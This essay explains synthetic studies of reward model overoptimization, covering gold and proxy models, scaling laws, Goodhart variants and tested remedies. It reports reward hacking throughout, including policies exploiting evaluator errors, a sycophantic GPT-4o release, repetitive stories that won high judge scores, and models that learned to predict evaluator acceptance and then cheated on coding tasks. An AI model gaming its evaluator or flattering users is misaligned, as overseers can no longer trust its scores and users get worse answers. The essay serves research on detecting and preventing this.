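# When policies outgrow the gold reward model in synthetic overoptimization studies

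## How a synthetic overoptimization study works

People cannot grade every answer by hand, so developers often train a language model to raise a score from a second model, called the reward model. Up to a point, higher scores go with better answers. Past that point, the score keeps rising while the answers stall or get worse, a failure known as reward model overoptimization. Most measurements of it come from synthetic studies, in which a large learned model replaces the people whose preferences the language model should be trained to satisfy.

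### Training against a learned score

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It takes a prompt and produces an answer. No one can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers estimate one from human choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave a comparison for every pair of answers. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. Finally,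 the team trained the policy with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO slightly adjusts the policy's weights to favor answers that score higher.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect with no further training. The policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that this simple method, with n set to 64, beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser.

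Both methods favor whatever raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the comparison data. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, and optimization lengthens the answers well past anything in that data, to where extra words no longer help. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economics adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training, Nathan Lambert distinguishes the problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its own task, whereas an overoptimized policy still scores well on new prompts, but by a measure that no longer tracks what users want. Lambert's main example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and rolled back three days later. Its answers were absurdly flattering, although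 offline benchmarks had looked good and trial users had preferred it.

### The gold model

To find where the true quality of the answers starts to fall, a researcher has to measure it at many points during optimization. This is expensive with human graders, because neighboring points differ only slightly and each one needs a large number of labels. Human preference data is still expensive. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

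Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by removing people from the experiment. Their design has five steps.

1. They took the reward model from InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (6B), and treated its score as the truth. This is the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer of each pair as the preferred one, every time and without noise. That gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team held back a tenth for testing.
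3. On the other 90,000 they trained proxy reward models, the smallest with 3 million parameters and the largest with 3 billion.
4. They optimized a policy, usually one of 1.2B parameters, against a single proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n. The gold score plays no part in this step.
5. The gold model scored the answers at each stage of the optimization.

All scores were shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. The proxy score rises throughout optimization, while the gold score rises at first, then flattens and falls.

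Four years later, researchers still use this design, now with bigger models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) labeled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B to 4B on them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 32B gold model to study creative writing, which has no answer key.

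### Distance from the start, and the two laws

The horizontal axis of these curves is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. Each answer the optimized policy gives has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. At 6 nats, an answer from the optimized policy is typically about 400 times as probable as it was under the starting policy.

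For best-of-n, the study computed the divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000, so each further nat requires nearly tripling the number of samples. The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, whose true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n, which is a reasonable assumption for paragraphs but a doubtful one for one-word replies.

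Gao and colleagues plotted everything against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. Writing R for the gold score, they fitted two laws:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted numbers, with separate values for each method and each proxy. α stands for what optimization buys at first: how much gold score comes with each unit of distance. β stands for how quickly that return wears away. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in a straight line forever. Larger proxies have smaller β, so their curves turn later and higher. In the law for reinforcement learning the penalty grows only with the logarithm of distance, and the turn is slower. (That formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as the paper acknowledges.)

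Suppose best-of-n has the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.16. At d = 1 the gold score is 1 × (0.8 − 0.16) = 0.64. The score peaks at α²/4β = 1.0 when d = α/2β = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly the best of 1,400 answers. By d = 4 it has dropped back to 0.64, and at d = 5 it is back to zero, where it started. Best-of-n rarely gets that far, since even d = 4 would take some 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning reaches much larger distances, but it also uses far more KL for the same gain, so a distance that is dangerous under one method may be harmless under the other.

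Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Aouad and colleagues have since supplied some theory for the rising part of the curve. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality, and the policy can learn about it only through M comparisons. The achievable gain then grows at most like the square root of the KL divergence, and further optimization cannot raise it beyond about the square root of log M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the limit by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed the square root of log M closely, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy.

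### Two gaps, one of them measured

A proxy's score can differ from what people want in two ways, because the proxy can differ from the gold model and the gold model can differ from people's preferences. A synthetic study measures the first gap directly, since it defines the gold score as the truth. The measurement is valid even if the gold model represents human preferences poorly, because it shows how a small model of any labeler fails when a policy is optimized against it.

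The second gap is between the gold model's scores and intended quality, meaning what people want from an answer. The design does not measure this gap. One of the paper's samples shows both gaps. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the best one.

| n | Answer picked (in brief) | Proxy score | Gold score |
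|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the right answer. The proxy scores the tornado far above it, but the gold model does not. This is the first gap, the kind of error the study counts. But the gold model also scores the pothole, the best of 30,000, slightly above the sponge. The study therefore treats the pothole as the best answer in the table and records the mistake as an improvement. Single questions are noisy and the fitted curves average over many of them, so one riddle can't show how common such cases are.

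How often reward models predict people's choices gives an estimate of the second gap before heavy optimization. In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them 72.4 percent of the time, and those of contractors left out of the training 69.6 percent. On ordinary answers, such a model therefore predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. The 32B gold model of Raychev and colleagues matches the popular vote on 79 percent of held-out pairs of Reddit stories. But people wrote those stories, and although some of the InstructGPT answers came from policies already optimized against a reward model, most came from policies that had only learned to imitate sample answers. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how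 a gold model ranks the unusual answers that heavy optimization produces.

Gao and colleagues wrote that overoptimization can come from a mismatch between a reward model and its labels, or from a mismatch between the labels and what people intend. They named the absence of the second mismatch from their setting as the main limitation of the work. Their example of it is a robotic hand trained on human feedback that only appeared, to the people judging it, to grasp a ball. With a learned gold model, the second mismatch has two parts, since the gold model can mispredict what its labelers would say and the labelers can misjudge what they want. In the LessWrong forum post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao suspected that the omitted mismatch holds most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches human intent.

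The paper also lists correlation between reward models as a concern. In the original study, the proxy and gold models share an architecture and a style of pretraining, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. When the two models share an error, their scores agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

### How a policy outgrows the gold model

All of this matters more as policies improve, and a policy can outgrow its gold model in two ways. The first is to pass the gold model's competence ceiling, the level of answer quality above which it can no longer rank answers correctly. For example, a gold model might separate sound proofs from nonsense but miss subtle gaps. Once all of the policy's proofs are good enough to pass as sound, a careful proof scores no higher than a careless one. The gold curve goes flat, and a reader may attribute that to overoptimization even though the proofs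 are still getting better. This can happen without the policy exploiting anything. The policy's ability to write proofs this good probably comes from its pretraining, because the gold model's labels carry no information about which of two good proofs is better.

The other way is gold exploitation, where the gold score rises because of the gold model's errors and not because answers improve. The curve then misleads in the opposite direction, rising while quality stays flat or drops. A policy doesn't need to be very capable for this to happen. The one in the pothole example had a fifth of the gold model's parameters, and choosing from enough samples was sufficient. Nothing in a synthetic study optimizes the gold score directly, so the policy picks up the gold model's errors only by luck or through a proxy that has learned them.

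Raychev and colleagues may have found a larger instance. In one run, a 4B policy earned high ratings from a 32B gold model even though 94 percent of its stories opened with the same line. The gold model receives only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect repetition across hundreds of prompts. It rated these stories 135 points higher, on the Elo scale used for chess, than those from a policy trained against a different kind of judge. A bigger language model preferred the repetitive policy's stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Forty comparisons by another learned judge cannot settle whether the gold ratings were wrong, but a 4B policy is unlikely to have written stories too good for a 32B model to rank.

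The original experiments provide little evidence about policies much stronger than their evaluator. Gao and colleagues tried two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B, and saw about the same amount of overoptimization in both. Even the larger policy was only the same size as the gold model. They did not think either policy was capable of actively manipulating a reward model, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that are.

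## What theory says about errors in the gold model

One could object that a policy cannot exploit its gold model, because the gold score is the truth by definition. On this view, the pothole is a better answer to the riddle than the sponge because its gold score is higher.

### Truth by stipulation

This defense is sound for the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Even if the gold model favored answers with many commas, the proxies would learn a rough version of this preference, the policy would overoptimize it, and the gap between the two scores would still correctly measure the proxies' failure to imitate the gold model. Gao and colleagues claim only this in their forum post.

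Most people who cite the scaling laws want to apply them to models trained on human feedback, but the stipulation does not cover that use. *The Veto Variable* (2026), an argument about human override of AI systems, applies the laws this way, with the caveat that any inference to deployed systems inherits the limits of a synthetic evaluation. This use assumes that the gold model is about as hard for a small network to imitate as people are; otherwise, the measured gap will be the wrong size. It also assumes that a higher gold score means a better answer, even among the odd answers that optimization produces.

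Both assumptions are doubtful when the proxy and the gold model are similar networks. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when one was used to select the best of n answers, reward models from the same pretraining run scored the selected answers higher than reward models from other runs did, and larger models showed the same gap. The models of Gao and colleagues differ in size, so they come from separate pretraining runs and should avoid this effect. However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors common to all five runs, such as overrating formulaic answers. A gold model from the same family may well have such errors too.

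Errors can also enter through the labels. If the gold model scores potholes higher than sponges, it labels the pothole as the better answer, and the proxy trains on that label. A proxy trained on human choices would not learn the mistake this way.

The gold model's training data determines how it should rank ordinary answers, but many different networks fit that data equally well and can disagree about answers far from it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models, which agreed on ordinary answers, disagreed more and more about a policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on. When two of these models rank the same pair of answers in opposite ways, at least one is wrong, and a study that used it as the gold model would have recorded the wrong ranking as the truth.

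Raychev and colleagues raise a related worry about their own results, that a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the preferences of its original model when it scores unfamiliar stories. Their gold model and proxies all come from the Qwen3 family, so part of the agreement between them could reflect this shared origin. They propose comparing the 32B gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in training, but they have not done it. A policy can also share its pretraining with a reward model. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence for correlated errors suggests such a policy could exploit the reward model's blind spots, though that evidence does not test this.

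### A model with two errors

A small invented model illustrates the effect of inherited errors. Let U be the intended quality of an answer. The gold score is G = U + E, where E is the gold model's error. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so its score is P = G + N, where N is the error the proxy adds. U, E and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

Under these assumptions, a gain in the proxy score divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues derived this rule for a single error, the one between the proxy and the gold model. Applying it again gives the gap between the gold score and intended quality. Suppose that U has variance 1 and that E and N each have variance 0.25, for a total of 1.5. If selection raises the proxy score by p, the gold score rises by 1.25/1.5 of p, or 0.83p, and intended quality rises by 1/1.5 of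 p, or 0.67p. Researchers would see the 0.17p gap between the proxy and gold gains, but not the equal gap between the gains in gold score and intended quality. For the best of 1,000 answers, the average proxy score would be about 4.0, the gold score 3.3 and intended quality 2.6.

If the policy then gets stronger, most of its answers are good, so they differ less in quality. The variance of U falls to 0.25, while the errors stay the same.

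| Variance of true quality U | Variance of proxy's own error N | Gold gain | True gain | True gain per unit of gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.83p | 0.67p | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67p | 0.33p | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | p | 0.80p | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | p | 0.50p | 0.5 |

With the stronger policy, half of every gold point is error. The gold model makes the same errors as before, but there are fewer real differences between answers for it to detect.

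This result depends on E keeping its variance while U loses most of its own. If a strong policy's answers became more alike in every respect, the gold model's errors would shrink along with the differences in quality, and the ratio might stay the same. That seems unlikely to happen fully, because two correct and complete answers can still differ in length, tone and layout, and a reward model may respond to all of these.

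### A perfect proxy

The last two rows of the table set N to zero, so the proxy reproduces the gold score exactly. A commenter on Gao and colleagues' forum post pointed out that the proxy should approach this limit as its size and training data grow. The proxy and gold scores then keep rising together, and the study measures no overoptimization. But intended quality still rises by only 0.8p, or 0.5p for the stronger policy, because the proxy also copies the gold model's errors.

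Larger proxies have been found to overoptimize less, as measured by the gold model. In the theoretical model, a larger proxy has a smaller N, which helps the people the policy serves. For the best of 1,000 answers and a U of variance 1, removing N altogether raises the true gain from 2.6 to 2.9. It also raises the gold gain from 3.3 to 3.6, so the hidden gap between the two widens slightly. The last column of the table depends only on U and E, so no improvement to the proxy can change it. A penalty β that shrinks with proxy size could therefore show only that a big enough proxy is safe to optimize without limit by the gold model's standard. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived from the number of comparisons is likewise a ceiling on the gold score.

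E causes trouble mainly because the proxy inherits it. Suppose the proxy had instead learned from people, so that P = U + N, and the gold model were used only for the final scoring. If the gold model's errors were independent of the proxy's, selection on P would not favor them. They would average out over many prompts, and the gold gain would equal the true gain. Even a mediocre gold model can therefore measure the true gain fairly if it played no part in training the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues came close to this arrangement by training both their proxies and their larger evaluator on human preferences. They still worried that the shared training data might correlate the errors, and they added a second evaluator that was not trained on that data.

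*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, analyzing the scores cannot reveal an error that the proxy and the gold model share. Suppose both models give extra credit for a confident tone. The credit is correct if confidence really makes an answer better, but if confidence adds nothing, both models have the same error. Every answer gets the same scores in either case, so the scores cannot show which case is true. The proof covers any number of evaluators. Averaging over many reward models does not help, because an ensemble removes independent errors and keeps the shared ones, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also notes. Adding one stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors are unknown. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier alongside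 a separate judge.

Their paper also bounds how much the score can overstate quality when a policy draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the error in the score has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v is a bound on the error's variance. The formula leaves out any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises this limit by only about a quarter. Quality can suffer much more if the error has heavier tails.

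### Errors with heavy tails

In the two-error model, intended quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the scores. Gao and colleagues noticed the same thing about their version and concluded that something else had to explain their curves, because the gold score in their experiments does turn down. The two-error model leaves out at least three things that could cause a decline: errors with heavy tails, errors that depend on the quality of the answer, and changes in the errors as the policy moves away from its starting point.

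A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Earthquake losses are an example, since a single disaster can cause greater losses than decades of ordinary years. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if a reward has a heavy tail, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

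Suppose that the starting policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy draws 999 in 1,000 answers from the starting policy and the rest from that policy's answers that score above 10,000. The average score rises by about 10 or more. The probability of an answer scoring above 10,000 rises from one in a trillion to about one in a thousand, a factor of a billion. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, but it applies to only a thousandth of the answers, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.02 nats. If the starting policy's scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average by 10 would require at least 50 nats.

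If the extreme scores come from error, the new policy is no better than the original, because nearly all of its answers are the same and the exceptions are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the reward grows without limit while quality stays where it started. A limit on KL divergence does not rule out such a policy, though they don't claim that training must find it. The same failure occurs in a simpler kind of optimization that keeps only the answers scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining answers returns to the starting average as the threshold rises. If the tails are light and the error is independent of quality, quality can rise indefinitely as developers relax the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit.

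The outcome of a synthetic study depends on which error has the heavy tail. If it is N, the error the proxy adds, the gold score drops back toward its starting value, and the researchers can see the drop. If it is E, the gold model's own error, and the proxy has inherited it, selecting for a high proxy score favors answers with very large E. The gold score then rises with the proxy score while intended quality falls back to its starting level, so the researchers record a success. The proxy may inherit E only partially, because the labels record which of two answers the gold model scored higher but not by how much, and the proxy cannot learn from them how extreme the gold scores are.

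Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters, have heavy tails. On answers written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that including one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but they come from two small models and describe the whole reward rather than the error within it.

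Exploitation can also create a heavy tail that was absent at the start. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports on attacks that manipulate tokens directly to raise the score of an open reward model. Under the usual KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail, and the gold reward rose sharply and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making very rare outputs common more heavily, the gold reward usually rose and then leveled off. These gold rewards also came from a learned model, so the same caveat applies.

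Quality often has an upper limit, which makes things worse. For example, no answer to a riddle is better than the right one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, selecting for a higher score improves quality up to a point and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, quality rises and then falls back to the average of unselected answers. This happens even in their example where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the quality's, giving a correlation above 0.9999 between score and quality. As a rule of thumb for such errors, they calculate that a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top 14 percent of candidates, and that keeping only the top 1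 percent requires 0.99995. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 is ten times more selective than that. So a gold model could pass any realistic validation test on ordinary answers and still be worthless for ranking the top few.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the reward models of Gao and colleagues have light tails, as the open reward models do, and their errors are independent of quality, then the gold score should not have declined. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent, and that the features a proxy overrates may be ones that the gold model scores low. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy tails.

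If the gold model's errors are correlated with quality, selecting for a high gold score can lower quality even when both variables are normal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that each additional unit of score changes quality by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) units, where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive result, but a very strong policy may violate that assumption. With a = 0.25, b = 1 and c = −0.4, each additional point of gold score lowers quality by a third of a point. When answers vary more in the gold model's error than in quality, and the error tends to be higher for worse answers, selecting for a high gold score can select for bad answers.

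An error can also be both heavy-tailed and dependent on quality. In another of their examples, such an error tends to be larger for worse answers, and optimization drives quality to its minimum. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not predict the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which quality has no lower limit and falls indefinitely, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. An evaluator that grades competent answers consistently and gibberish erratically would resemble these examples, because under enough selection its highest scores would go to gibberish.

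Kwa and colleagues also describe the reverse pattern, in which an evaluator makes no errors on very good or very bad answers but is noisy on those within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors are normally distributed and unbiased. A middling answer with a large positive error reaches a very high score far more often than an excellent answer does on merit, so the top scores go to middling answers. (Their average quality approaches one standard deviation above the mean in the limit, not zero as the paper states, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a given score.) Optimization therefore stops finding excellent answers, even though the evaluator scores them all correctly.

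### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues classify the causes of overoptimization using a taxonomy from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once someone optimizes it.

In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The two-error model includes only this regressional effect. Gao and colleagues find it in the early part of their curves, where the gold score rises less steeply than the proxy score, and they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the size of the effect.

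**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization moves answers outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated, as when answers grow longer than any in the training data. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation. Gao and colleagues attribute β, and therefore the downturn, mainly to extremal Goodhart. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as greater robustness.

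In **causal Goodhart**, the proxy relies on a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal Goodhart will look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments.

**Adversarial.** The policy actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to do.

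These categories are less distinct than the list suggests. Another reader of the forum post doubted that the terms of a fitted formula could cleanly separate the effects. Gao replied that part of the regressional effect can be separated, but agreed that the rest is blurry. Distance from the starting policy is also an imperfect guide to extremal failure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a proxy can have large errors close to the starting policy, which optimization can exploit without going far.

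The taxonomy helps predict which remedies will work. Developers often collect new labels during training and fit a new proxy to the policy's latest answers. If they do this k times at equal distances, and α and β stay the same each time, the law for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold gain of βd log k. This gain comes entirely from reducing the extremal effect, and the regressional effect remains. In a synthetic study, however, the new labels come from the same gold model, so they correct the proxy where it differs from the gold model but repeat the gold model's own errors on the new answers.

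The gold model can make all four kinds of Goodhart error. E in the two-error model is its regressional error. It can also make extremal errors, since it learned from people's choices between ordinary answers, and it may reward length because the better answers in those choices tended to be longer. When the proxy shares an error, the error does not show up in α or β, because these coefficients describe only how the gold score changes with distance from the initial policy.

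Even that description would fail for an adversarial policy, and Gao and colleagues suggest that their laws might then break down abruptly. The laws are smooth because they average over policies that find errors gradually, through sampling or small updates. A policy that can predict its evaluator's mistakes could exploit them directly. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. In that case, KL divergence would no longer indicate how much exploitation to expect.

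Some evidence now suggests that models can learn to make such predictions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studies models trained on coding tasks with an imperfect evaluator. It distinguishes a model's assessment of whether its solution does the intended task from its prediction of whether the evaluator will accept it. In one training environment, visible cheating appeared only once direct probes could also detect that the model had internalized the evaluator's standard, and the effect appeared in more than one model family. In a synthetic study, the reward comes from the proxy, so training would reward a policy with this ability for predicting only the proxy's mistakes. Exploiting those mistakes would also raise the gold score wherever the gold model makes the same ones.

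## Experiments scored by a learned gold model

A policy is most likely to outgrow its gold model when the two are close in ability. Few studies compare the two models' abilities directly, but parameter counts allow a rough comparison. After the original experiments, three studies used gold models to test remedies for overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored each answer with several proxies. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained the proxy to discard information that did not help it predict preferences. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, made the policy more cautious where the proxy's score was uncertain. The table compares these three studies with the original and two from autumn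 2026.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Policies | Largest policy as a share of the gold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 6B | 3M to 3B | 1.2B and 6B | 100% |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | 7B | 7M, 44M and 1.3B | 1.4B | 20% |
| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | 7B | 70M, 410M and 1.4B | 1.4B | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 13B | 7B | 7B | 54% |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | 70B | 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 4B | 6% |
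| Raychev and colleagues, 2026 | 32B | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 8B | 25% |

No policy was larger than its gold model, and only one, the larger policy in the original study, was the same size. The four studies from before 2025 are now out of date because their policies were far weaker than current models. The two recent studies use better policies but also much larger gold models, so they come no closer to the case where a policy surpasses its gold model.

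Parameter counts can be a poor guide to relative ability when models come from different generations. Aouad and colleagues used a 4B Qwen3 model as their policy, which is newer than the Llama 3.3 model their 70B gold model is based on. About a third of their test prompts concern coding and a tenth concern mathematics. In these subjects, a small recent model may come closer to an older large one than its size suggests, but they did not measure this.

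Researchers usually defend their choice of gold model by comparing it with the proxies. Coste and colleagues call a 7B gold model reasonable because their largest proxy has 1.3B parameters, and Miao and colleagues argue the same way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which retrains the proxy over several rounds, also makes this argument for pairing a 7B gold model with proxies of 70M and 160M. The argument is fair for measuring how proxies fail, because the gold model should be as hard for a small network to imitate as human labelers are. But whether the gold model can rank a policy's answers depends on how it compares with the policy. Leaving out that comparison probably did little harm when the policies had 1.4B parameters.

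### Policy size in the original study

Gao and colleagues optimized 1.2B and 6B policies against the same 12M proxy to test their expectation that a larger policy would find the proxy's errors sooner. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost equal gaps between proxy and gold scores. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 6B policy had reached a lower KL divergence than the 1.2B policy. A repeat with a 3B proxy gave similar results.

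They suggest this may be because this kind of training can be viewed as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, but would put no more pressure on the proxy.

The experiment tests whether larger policies exploit the proxy more. It can't detect exploitation of the gold model, because the gold score was the only measure of quality. The 6B policy's smaller gain also has two possible explanations. The team's interpretation was that the policy started out better and so had less room to improve. But the measured gain would also be smaller if the gold model couldn't tell good answers from very good ones. The team's explanation is more plausible for the 12M proxy, which is so weak that it is unlikely to steer a policy toward answers the 6B gold model can't tell apart. The other explanation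 is harder to dismiss for the 3B proxy.

Gao and colleagues also tested only two policy sizes, which differ by a factor of five, and warned that a trend might appear with more. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* still cites the result to help justify its choice of policy.

### Remedies tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues trained five proxies from one pretrained model, changing only the random seed, and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Optimizing against a single proxy led to overoptimization. Using the lowest score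 or the disagreement penalty prevented this, and the final gold score was about 30 percent higher than with a single proxy when labels were clean and up to 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

The flipped labels make the setup look more like human data, but they differ in kind from the gold model's own errors. Random flips largely cancel out over 46,000 comparisons, but all five proxies learn any consistent error in the labels. Because the proxies then agree on that error, penalizing their disagreement does not correct it.

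Miao and colleagues' remedy has the same limit. Their proxy compresses each answer into a short internal code, and training penalizes any information in the code that does not help predict which answer the labeler preferred. In their simulations with 1.4B proxies, the gold score kept rising instead of eventually falling, as it did with a standard proxy. The method is meant to remove features irrelevant to human preference, but in a synthetic study the labeler is the gold model, so a feature that the gold model wrongly rewards helps predict the labels, and the proxy keeps it.

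Zhang and colleagues estimated how far to trust each proxy score by measuring how closely the proxy's internal representation of the answer resembled its representations of answers in the comparison data. They then trained the policy against the most pessimistic scores consistent with that uncertainty. In a synthetic test with a 13B gold model, the gold score eventually fell under ordinary PPO but not under the new method. They also tested the method without a gold model, using proxies trained on human preferences. Both GPT-4 and human labelers compared the resulting policies, because GPT-4 alone favored answers according to their position. On a summarization task, the new method's answers won 75 percent of comparisons against PPO's and lost 18 percent. On a dialogue task, they won 31 percent and lost 20 percent, with the rest tied.

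The gold model and the partly human check ranked the methods the same way. This supports using synthetic studies for their most common purpose, choosing between methods. A gold model can rank methods correctly even if it misjudges many individual answers, provided that neither method exploits its errors much more than the other. The policies were 7B-parameter models from the first LLaMA generation, so this result provides little evidence about models that might surpass their judges.

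### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved in September 2026 for a proxy trained on M comparisons has an exact form:

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here Δ is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among the possible answers, and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Only a fraction p of all possible answers suits a given prompt.

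The bound is the smaller of two limits. The limit with K holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot favor rare, high-scoring answers very strongly. The limit with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other answers, so the policy can at best choose the best of these. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

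Suppose p is 0.01, a value invented for illustration. With 600 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 2.3σ, and KL beyond 2.6 nats does not raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons and a KL budget of 8 nats, the KL budget limits the gain to 4σ. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that achieves a gain within a constant factor of the bound.

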